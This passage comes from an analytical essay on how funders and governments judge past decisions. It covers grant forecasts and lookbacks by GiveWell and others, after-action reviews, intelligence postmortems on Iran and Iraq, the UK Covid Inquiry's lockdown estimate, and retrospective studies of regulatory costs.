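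Prieto found no clear link between accuracy and how far ahead people were forecasting. This offers only limited reassurance to a funder with long-term goals, because just 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead, and investigators probably avoided distant questions that seemed hopeless to forecast.

Most of Prieto's examples ask whether a grantee would reach a milestone, which can happen on a grant that was a bad idea. The Brier score also counts every question equally. Suppose an investigator gives 90% to nine routine milestones, all of which the grantee reaches, and 90% to the research agenda proving useful, which it doesn't. The average score is

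(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09

This is an excellent score, but the forecaster was badly wrong about the only question that mattered. Prieto made the same general point, that a forecast's probability is unrelated to its importance. He suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy, though those are also the questions least likely to resolve.

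These seem to be the latest accuracy figures Open Philanthropy has published. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers still often make such predictions. It closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants from other funds.

GiveWell has a smaller record, with similar results. According to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), GiveWell's researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Events they thought unlikely happened a little more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened a little less often. They were also too optimistic about how quickly grantees and GiveWell itself would get things done. In January 2022, for example, they gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would rate a programme of chlorine dispensers at least six to eight times as cost-effective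 as giving people cash, but by then they didn't have enough new data to update the rating.

### GiveWell's lookbacks

A lookback compares how much good a grant did with what the funder expected. GiveWell published its first two in July 2025. One covered a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated. The other covered a $7.5 million grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements. GiveWell published more lookbacks in 2026.

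| Programme | Result compared with expectations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria | 7,900 deaths averted, not 4,300 | Cost per child was about $20, not $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl, Nigeria (first two years) | 450 deaths averted, not 2,200 | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children getting supplements anyway |
| Fortify Health, fortified flour in India | About twice as cost-effective | Reached more people and spent less |
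| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in Africa | About a third as many users | Actual use was far below the estimate |
| Against Malaria Foundation, bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective, or slightly more | Child deaths fell by about 25%, as expected |
| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | About as cost-effective | More clinics stocked the drug |

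The table shows how uncertain GiveWell's original estimates were. Two of the six programmes did about twice as well as expected, and one averted about a fifth as many deaths as expected. The table doesn't show how GiveWell's grants do on average, because GiveWell chose which ones to review partly for their size and relevance to upcoming decisions.

The figures for deaths prevented, including the 7,900 children, are estimates too. GiveWell put new data on costs and enrolment into a model that relies on an older trial of the programme and other research on vaccines. If that research overstates how many deaths vaccination prevents in northern Nigeria, both the original estimate and the new one are too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

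A reviewer can also make a mistake nearly as large as the surprise they report. Twelve days after publishing the New Incentives lookback, GiveWell found an error in it. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* explains that the first version said about $120 million in grants had averted or would avert roughly 27,000 deaths, and that the corrected figure was about 45,000. The first version was also misleading because it included money that New Incentives hadn't yet spent and infants it hadn't yet enrolled, so GiveWell rewrote the page around the initial $17 million. The correction raised the estimate of deaths averted by two-thirds, and the headline finding was that the $17 million had done 84% more good than expected. GiveWell deserves credit for explaining this publicly, and the error is a good reason to have someone else check the calculations.

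Even a correct lookback doesn't show whether the original decision was good. New Incentives' costs fell partly because it grew and looked for savings, and partly because Nigeria's currency lost value, which GiveWell's analysts are unlikely to have foreseen. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell programme director said that the grant had been a borderline case and that turning it down would have been a mistake. That is true given what GiveWell knows now, but rejecting a borderline grant might have been reasonable given what it knew in 2020.

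### How the reviews improved

The review of the chlorine dispensers shows why a funder needs evidence from outside the grantee. Evidence Action had installed about as many dispensers as planned, so a forecast about installation would have come true. Its own surveys suggested that many people were using them. Then a study that GiveWell had funded in Kenya found much lower use in some of the same areas. The two datasets weren't strictly comparable, so GiveWell and Evidence Action commissioned independent surveys, which confirmed the problem.

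GiveWell thinks Evidence Action's surveyors departed from the written procedure in several ways, such as in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. The effects of such errors multiply, so three that each inflate the result by 45% would together triple it. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant, which had been worth about $65 million.

For the bed nets, GiveWell also tried to measure deaths directly. Campaigns reached Congo's provinces at different times, so its researchers compared children born just before a campaign with children born just after. This works if nothing else that affects children's survival changed at the same time as the campaigns. GiveWell also hired a survey firm to interview people in five provinces, deliberately including places where campaigns had gone badly. Interviewees described fraud, favouritism and nets being used to build rafts. GiveWell says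 the data for this analysis had existed for years, but the work became practical only once it had more staff, and AI tools that helped with the statistics and interview transcripts.

Its reviewers now also try to separate surprises they should have foreseen from those they couldn't have. They decided they should have foreseen the presidential election that delayed a malaria vaccine programme in Kenya, but couldn't have foreseen the Covid-19 pandemic, which delayed the Tanzanian programme. The election is a convincing case because its date was known in advance. When events are less clear-cut, hindsight bias could easily lead reviewers to misclassify a surprise.

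### Why health is the easy case

GiveWell can count the children vaccinated and the bed nets delivered, and randomised trials have measured how vaccines and nets affect survival. Most of the benefit comes within a few years, and almost everyone agrees that it is a benefit.

The Tanzanian grants were harder to judge. GiveWell gave Results for Development $13 million to advise the government on treating children with pneumonia, and the share of clinics stocking the right form of amoxicillin rose from 48% to 90%. But the government had asked for help because it already wanted to stock more of the drug, so availability might have risen anyway. GiveWell therefore looked at medicines the programme hadn't targeted, such as paracetamol. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, which suggests that the advice made some difference. Officials also said that the advisers had improved the government's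 model for forecasting demand, which is useful evidence, although people who receive free help have some reason to praise it.

Advice to a government on AI policy has all the problems of the Tanzanian grants. Even if the government adopts the policy, a reviewer also has no trial results from which to calculate the benefit, because no trial has measured how much a licensing law or a safety standard reduces the risk of catastrophe.

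### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made small, speculative grants, many for work on AI safety. EA Funds, which ran it, says the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked into the grants from two early rounds at least two years after the fund made them.

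| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks. In his table, though, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and they received 41% of the money. He could find little about six others, so the true share of grants that did so could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

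Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches, partly to see how much an outsider could learn. At first he took a lack of public information about a grant as a sign that it had failed. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a critic who assumes that a project with no visible output failed will sometimes be wrong. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

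Even when a grant clearly succeeded, its most important effects can be hard to judge. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led people to become researchers or donors, or had changed society in some broader way, which he said was what really mattered.

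He kept most of the individual ratings private but showed them to some of the fund's managers. A harsh public verdict might be mistaken, and it could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. The policy is considerate, but outsiders can't check his ratings and grantees can't correct them.

The fund later commissioned further evaluations of its grants and said it was unhappy with the results. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which plans to publish quarterly reports and expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. Donors could judge the new fund better if its staff recorded in advance which grants they thought most likely to return more.

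### Manifund and ACX Grants

Manifund gives experts budgets to pass on as grants, which it calls regrants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, picked three regrants that had gone well and three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. Richardson called the review "low-confidence, hot takes". One of the poor fits was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks had directed to a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson liked the publication but thought that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own projects could give to them directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old.

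Richardson was mainly asking whether a regrant was early and whether other funders would have missed the project. These are useful questions, and a reviewer can answer them without knowing whether the research will ever matter.

Manifund has since tried to estimate the value of its best-known success. In August 2023 its experts gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group studying how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and divides it by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regrants.

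This treats Timaeus as a startup but leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes as a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the 2023 investors' stake would have shrunk to about half its original size by 2026 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The return would then be about 27-fold and the stake worth $3.9 million, less than the programme's total cost.

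The calculation also has more basic problems. It measures how much money another funder later gave, and funding for AI safety has grown enormously since 2023. It also credits the early donors with everything that followed, although Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding. If he was right, Manifund's grant let Timaeus start some months earlier. That could still be very valuable in a fast-moving field, but nobody has estimated how valuable.

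Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Like the same argument from DARPA's famous successes, this is partly right if payoffs have heavy tails, but someone first has to show that the successes were valuable enough and that the grants caused them.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has given away about $3 million through ACX Grants, asked his grantees how they had done and published their answers with his comments in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Many hadn't replied, some because his request had gone to their spam folders. Some answers were hard to interpret. One group campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, perhaps to sabotage the proposal, and the rival unexpectedly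 passed. Alexander wondered whether that counted as a success.

The lobbying groups impressed him most. He thought one of them had gone a long way towards repaying the cost of the whole programme, partly by getting the Australian government to take AI risk more seriously. This is one of the largest benefits he claims for the programme and among the hardest to check. He suspected that lobbyists are good at making themselves sound successful, and he had heard other grantmakers worry that an apparently excellent lobbying group was doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

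Alexander also tried a rough valuation. Startups that grew out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to such startups, so if the rest did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He rightly offered this only as a sanity check, because the $10 million figure depends on the assumption that the charitable grants did as well as the startups, which is what he was trying to find out.

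He also concluded that when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would succeed, his doubt had nearly always been justified. This could be valuable advice, but he was recalling his doubts after learning the results. He could have tested this conclusion if he had written a probability beside each application.

### Paying for results afterwards

Some funders have tried to avoid predicting by paying for projects that have already succeeded, which is called retroactive funding. Investors pay for a project at the start in return for a share of any later prize, often as an "impact certificate". A funder later reviews what the projects achieved and buys the certificates of those that did well. Investors who are good at spotting promising projects make money and can back more of them.

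Manifund ran a first small round on forecasting projects, with $20,000 to $40,000 in funding and prizes. The system worked, but the projects didn't seem quite as good as those in the original ACX Grants. In 2024 Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the other applicants look for investors through Manifund. The comparison between the two methods was unfair because he had already funded the projects he liked best. After three such programmes, Manifund said it had struggled to interest investors and hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. It still hopes to bring certificates to AI safety.

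Retroactive funding also brings back hindsight bias. Weinberg, who worked on the scheme, says that the final funders were asked to value a success as they would have valued the project beforehand, adjusted for its probability of success. Suppose a funder would have paid $10,000 for a project with a 25% chance. The right price for a success is then

$10,000 / 0.25 = $40,000

and investors who put in $10,000 break even on average. But the funder sets the price after learning that the project succeeded. If that knowledge raises the remembered probability by 10.8 points, the average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the funder will think the chance was about 36% and pay about $28,000. Investors then get back only about $7,000 on average for every $10,000, and lose the most on long shots, which are the projects the scheme was supposed to encourage. An estimate written down before the project starts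 would prevent this, but then the funder is making predictions again.

The final funder also has to be able to recognize success. Manifund chose forecasting for its first round because Alexander felt qualified to judge it. A funder who pays campaigners only after an AI law passes still has to decide whether the law was worth paying for.

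## After-action reviews, postmortems and public inquiries

Lookbacks compare a grant with figures the funder wrote down earlier. Armies, software companies and governments more often review an event by asking the people involved what happened and why. Good evidence shows that such reviews help teams that will soon repeat the same task. Reviewers of a decision that a government makes only once have the much harder task of estimating what would have happened under another choice.

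### How armies and software companies review events

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Before that, senior officers lectured units on their mistakes, usually in a negative tone, which seemed to make the units worse. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, the new method drew partly on army historians' interviews with soldiers straight after battle in the Second World War.

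The army publishes manuals on the method, including the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013). A typical review has five steps:

1. Before the exercise, leaders choose the observers and decide when and where the review will take place and who will attend.
2. Afterwards, the leader explains the ground rules and reminds everyone what the unit was supposed to do, and to what standard.
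3. The soldiers reconstruct what actually happened, usually in chronological order.
4. They discuss why events differed from the plan, and what went well as well as what went badly.
5. They agree on what to keep and what to change next time.

The leader of an after-action review is supposed to ask open questions and let the soldiers find the answers. *A Team Training Field Research Study* reports that in practice the army's reviews are often hurried and cover only what the unit could have done better. Soldiers who never discuss why something worked may stop doing it.

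Software companies such as Google and Etsy popularised a similar exercise, the blameless postmortem. After an outage, engineers assemble a timeline from system logs and messages, measure the effect on users, identify the conditions that allowed the failure, and assign each repair to a named person. They assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. If an engineer deleted a database by mistake, the reviewers ask why the system accepted the command without a warning.

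The main reason for leaving out blame is that frightened people hide things. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) cites research on staff appraisals in which people who expected punishment became defensive and shared less information. But a review that assumes everyone acted sensibly can't also find out whether they did. A foundation could use a blameless postmortem to improve how it checks grantees' budgets, but would need another method to learn which of its programme officers had good judgment.

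### What the experiments measured

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found large benefits from after-action reviews and similar debriefs.

| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2013 | 2021 |
| Studies | 31, with 46 separate samples | 61 |
| Size | 2,136 people or teams | 915 teams and 3,499 individuals |
| What improved | Performance | Several measures of training success |
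| Average effect (Cohen's d) | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The 25% improvement in performance that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report matches a change in rank, not a quarter more output or a quarter fewer mistakes. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 means that the average team with a debrief does better than 75% of the teams without one, instead of 50%. That is still an impressive improvement from a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

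The true effect may be smaller. Three samples had very large effects, between 2.8 and 4.7, and leaving them out lowers the average to 0.54. Studies that used subjective ratings found an average effect of 1.07, compared with 0.58 for objective measures. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to debriefs at random.

The meta-analyses differ on who should run the discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator were three times as effective as those without one, but only two of their samples, with 53 people or teams in total, had no facilitator. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) used more data and found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. It also found that objective records such as video helped.

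For a funder, the bigger problem is that people were practising in simulations in 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples. The other six, from real work, had an average effect of 0.56, which is encouraging but rests on few studies. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, says that most of the rigorous research comes from training, such as soldiers finding their way across country and junior doctors reviving a simulated newborn. In tasks like these, everyone soon knows whether the team succeeded, and the team can try again.

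A foundation that chooses a ten-year strategy for AI governance gets neither a quick result nor a second attempt. Its staff can compare what they planned with what they did, but they won't learn from this whether another strategy would have been better. The experiments do support reviewing the parts of grantmaking that recur every few weeks, such as interviewing applicants and checking references.

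### Reasonable analysts, wrong conclusions

In 1978, American intelligence analysts believed the Shah of Iran was secure, and a few months later a revolution overthrew him. In 2002 they said Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found any such programmes after the 2003 invasion. The CIA hired the political scientist Robert Jervis to help it understand both failures, as the Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* recounts.

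Jervis (2011), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, argued that much of the reasoning behind both mistakes was sensible. The Shah had a strong army and had crushed protests before, so analysts expected him to do so again if he was in real danger. When he held back, they inferred that the danger wasn't serious. Almost nothing short of the Shah's fall could have proved them wrong, and Jervis thought they should have noticed how little evidence they had for their confidence.

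Analysts studying Iraq knew that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, and put up with ruinous sanctions instead of cooperating fully. The obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

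Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Iraq has weapons at 80%, and believes that inspectors would miss them 70% of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance should fall to

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 74%

The analyst has reasoned correctly but still thinks, wrongly, that Iraq probably has weapons. After three independent searches of the same quality, the analyst would put the probability at 58%.

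Official reviewers were much harsher. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the agencies' 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. It also blamed groupthink, saying analysts had assumed the weapons programmes existed and read ambiguous evidence as confirming this. Jervis agreed that the agencies had been overconfident but objected that the official reviews tended to infer that the reasoning was poor because the estimate turned out to be wrong.

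The disagreement is partly about how much certainty matters. Jervis has a strong case that the analysts were not incompetent, because believing that Iraq had weapons was reasonable. But a president deciding whether to invade needs to know whether the chance that Iraq has weapons is 60% or 95%, and the 2002 estimate stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. For that decision, the overconfidence was a serious failure, even if the analysts were reasonable in thinking weapons were likely.

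Other critics put more of the blame on politicians. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, stresses pressure from the White House and quotes an account in which the public campaign for war began before the agencies had written their estimate. If that account is right, a better estimate might not have prevented the invasion. In response to the charge of political pressure, Jervis said that the administration had also pushed for evidence linking Iraq to al-Qaeda, and that the CIA's analysts had resisted. This is some evidence of their independence, though the pressure may have been easier to resist on a claim they doubted than on one they already believed.

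Jervis also criticised reviewing only failures. "We almost never do postmortems on successes," he said in a talk reported in The Duke Chronicle's *Jervis talks difficulties post war analyses* (2010). This is the reverse of the problem with tracing studies. If analysts relied on a few weak sources in eight out of ten failures, that doesn't show that weak sources caused the failures if analysts also relied on them in eight out of ten successes. Foundations that hold postmortems only on disappointing grants will have the same difficulty.

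### Locking down a week earlier

Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much a verdict can depend on a counterfactual. The government advised people to limit their contacts on March 16, 2020, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on March 23. In November 2025 the Inquiry concluded that the four governments of the United Kingdom had done "too little, too late". It said that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

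The figure comes from a model that Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) describe in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They simulated each of England's seven health service regions separately, with people moving from susceptible to infected and then to recovery, hospital or death. They adjusted the model until it matched the records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood, which let them estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each stage. They then reran the simulation with the restrictions on different dates.

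| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in the first wave | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The second figure is 23,000 higher than the first. If the 48,600 is right, the interval implies that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

A week matters so much because infections were growing exponentially. If restrictions had the same effect whenever they began, starting everything a week earlier would shrink the wave to roughly

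2^(−7/d)

of its size, where d is the number of days infections took to double. With a doubling time of seven days, the wave would be half as large. With 3.5 days, it would be a quarter as large. Knock and colleagues' result is close to the first case. A simpler model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* is close to the second, with 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by June 1. Both models agree that acting earlier would have saved many lives, but they differ by about 11,000 deaths.

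In February 2026 Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the number. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, the regulator said the summary was wrong to claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. It had confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The regulator stressed that it wasn't questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

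The second point means that the 23,000 figure applies to a different policy from the one in the Inquiry's summary. In the model, people start limiting their contacts around March 9 and lockdown follows on March 16. In the Inquiry's summary, the government does nothing new until March 16 and then locks down. More people would have been infected by then, so this policy would presumably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for it.

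In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on later summaries. He pointed out that the full report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved the 23,000, and that the original paper hadn't made clear which measures it moved. He also said that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses. That is a fair defence of the general conclusion, since two quite different models support it, but not of the specific number that most of the press coverage repeated.

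Other critics doubt the conclusion itself. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). An article in UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed studies of how lockdowns affected mortality. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) questions whether full lockdowns were needed to reverse waves of infection, since people may already have changed their behaviour enough. Knock and colleagues, however, found that only national lockdowns reliably made infections fall.

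Daily death counts can't easily show whether voluntary changes in behaviour or the lockdown did more to reduce infections, because people die at varying intervals after infection, which blurs the peak. Mobility data and antibody surveys are a better guide. If voluntary changes caused most of the reduction, much of the benefit in Knock and colleagues' simulation may come from starting those changes earlier, and the case for a mandatory lockdown is weaker than the Inquiry's summary suggests.

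The estimate also stops on July 1, and Knock and colleagues warn that a smaller first wave could have led to a larger second one unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* criticizes officials more generally for measuring the short-term benefits of their policies in detail while neglecting the long-term harms. A full verdict on timing would include the effects on schooling, jobs and other illnesses, though the simpler model suggests that acting a week earlier could also have halved the time spent in full lockdown.

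Hallett said in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that covering four governments had allowed the Inquiry to compare their choices in the same emergency. This was little help in judging the date of the first lockdown, because all four imposed it at the same time. The Inquiry found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on the government in London. If one of them had acted a week earlier, the Inquiry would have had a real comparison as well as the simulated one.

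Even a perfect simulation wouldn't show that ministers made a bad decision, because that depends on what they knew at the time. Knock and colleagues used data up to December 2020, which nobody had in March. The Inquiry had to rely on evidence of what ministers knew, including testimony from 166 witnesses, to decide whether they should have acted sooner. It found that all four governments had failed to appreciate the threat, partly because the health department had given misleading assurances. The witnesses already knew how the pandemic had turned out when they testified, so documents from early 2020 are probably a better guide to what ministers knew.

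### Records made before the result

Decision-makers can make later reviews easier by keeping a decision journal. Each dated entry records what they chose, which options they rejected, their reasons, how likely they thought various results were, and what would change their mind. Unlike a list of predictions, the journal lets reviewers check the reasons even if the outcome never becomes clear.

Suppose a foundation funds one AI policy institute and rejects another because it expects a second foundation to pay for it. Nobody may ever know which institute would have done more good. But within a year the foundation can learn whether the second funder paid, and after 50 such decisions it will know whether it can trust such predictions. It might also have helped the Iran analysts to try writing down what would change their minds, because they might have seen that the only convincing sign of danger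 would come too late to be useful.

The evidence for decision journals is mostly indirect. Experiments on hindsight bias give a good reason to keep one, but they don't show that it improves later decisions. The large effects in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis don't apply to journals, because the meta-analysis excluded private diaries and required at least one other source of information. People can also write their journals defensively if they expect a hostile reader.

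The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, takes place before a project starts. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn, and the team revises the plan. The exercise gives people permission to criticise a colleague's plan when they would otherwise hesitate. A team planning a campaign to regulate AI should also imagine that the law passed and made things worse.

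Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. In the 1989 experiment he cited, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington examined the number and kinds of reasons people gave, but didn't test whether the reasons were correct. More reasons may still be useful to a planning team, but some of them will be distractions.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the ordinary way or listed its pros and cons. This helps if planners are overconfident, as they often are, but a team with a sound plan could lose confidence too. The researchers didn't test whether participants' lower confidence was more accurate.

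A funder that already makes predictions about its grants could run that test. It could toss a coin for each new grant, hold an hour-long premortem if it lands heads, and have staff write their forecasts afterwards in both cases. If premortems improve judgment, the forecasts for grants that had one should have lower Brier scores. The test would cover only the questions that resolve.

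## Evaluating policies and regulations after adoption

Evaluators can also look back at ordinary regulations, which provide many cases to learn from. American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them. Years later, evaluators can estimate what the rules actually cost and achieved, and check whether the agencies' forecasts tend to be wrong in one direction.

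The second estimate, made after adoption, also needs a counterfactual. Before adoption, analysts have to predict what will happen with and without the rule. Afterwards, they can observe what happens with the rule, but they still have to estimate what firms would have done without it.

Sometimes it isn't even obvious whether a forecast was too high or too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give a hypothetical example in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. Regulators expect 100 factories to each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per factory. There turn out to be 200 factories, each emitting only 50 units a day, and each spends $100,000 to get down to 25.

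| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per factory | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Daily emissions removed | 7,500 units | 5,000 units |
| Cost per unit removed | about $2,670 | $4,000 |

The forecast was twice the actual cost per factory, equal to the actual total cost, and a third below the actual cost per unit of pollution removed. The example also assumes the factories would have kept emitting 50 units each without the rule. If new machinery would have brought them down to 40 anyway, the rule removed only 3,000 units (200 × 15), and some of the $100,000 probably paid for machines the factories were already going to buy.

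### Do regulators overestimate costs?

Industry groups tend to say that agencies understate the cost of rules, and environmental groups tend to say that agencies overstate it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. If errors in each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

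The agencies were much better at estimating the cost of each unit of pollution removed. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace safety agency, these estimates were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Total costs came out lower than forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Sometimes firms had been polluting less than the agency thought, and sometimes they didn't fully comply. The steel industry, for instance, spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't obey it. When a rule costs less because it removes less pollution, its benefits are smaller too.

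In other cases people found cheaper ways to comply. Officials estimated that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Rules that let firms choose how to cut pollution, for example by trading permits, consistently cost less per unit than agencies had forecast. But innovation takes time, and Harrington and colleagues point out that industry protests often delay a rule for years. A forecast that now looks too high might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

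Firms also have good reason to complain when an agency underestimates their costs, and nobody has as strong a reason to correct an overestimate. This could make the agency's forecasts too high even if its analysts are honest.

Later studies lean the same way, but less convincingly.

| Study | Cost forecasts compared | Too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
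| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine new case studies and counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later estimate. The tally of ten overestimates and two underestimates supports the earlier finding less strongly than it appears to, because five of the overestimates come from one study of household appliances and four from one study of a loan programme in four states. Counting each case study once gives three overestimates and two underestimates, which is no evidence of a general tendency. The appliance study also credited the rules with any technical progress that the forecasters had missed, including progress that would have happened anyway.

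Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare total costs with the forecast for only three of the rules, using partial data, so they drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts over- or underestimate costs. EPA (2014) also drew no general conclusion from its own *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations*, in which its economists had trouble separating spending on pollution control from firms' other investments at the time.

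For 10 of the 13 rules, Fraas and colleagues found that firms complied in ways the EPA hadn't expected. The agency expected most car factories to install equipment to capture fumes from painting, but they mostly switched to cleaner paints. It expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6%. An agency can still get the total roughly right if such mistakes cancel out, so a single accurate forecast is weak evidence that its analysts understood the industry.

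All of these samples have a selection problem. Half of the 28 studies are about power stations, because power companies have to report unusually detailed data. Harrington and colleagues could include a rule only if somebody had already studied its costs in detail. Eight of the 25 rules in their 1999 version used market incentives, which very few American rules do. The safest conclusion is that, among the rules economists chose to study, total costs were overestimated more often than underestimated. This evidence does not justify cutting every new cost forecast by a quarter.

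### Finding a comparison

The better retrospective studies compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, usually by difference-in-differences. Other comparisons can also work. For example, an American rule on egg farms was meant to reduce food poisoning from *Salmonella enteritidis*, which people catch mainly from eggs. According to Morgenstern, the economist Randall Lutter compared these infections with those from other types of salmonella, which have the same risk factors but are common in poultry and not in eggs. Lutter couldn't detect any effect. The rule may still have had one, but the forecast of benefits now looks too high.

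Comparisons of this kind have exposed errors in other forecasts too. When the EPA regulated air and water pollution from paper mills together, chloroform emissions fell almost exactly as much as predicted, relative to mills the rule didn't cover. Benzene and similar compounds fell by about half as much as predicted, and fine dust didn't detectably fall. A reviewer who checked only chloroform would have concluded that the rule was a complete success.

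The loan programme in Morgenstern's sample paid for better sewage treatment. Its evaluators compared plants that got a loan with rejected applicants in the same state. The loans made the water cleaner, but the plants that received them had been cleaner to begin with, so the money may have gone where it was least needed. A study of the funded plants alone would have missed this difference.

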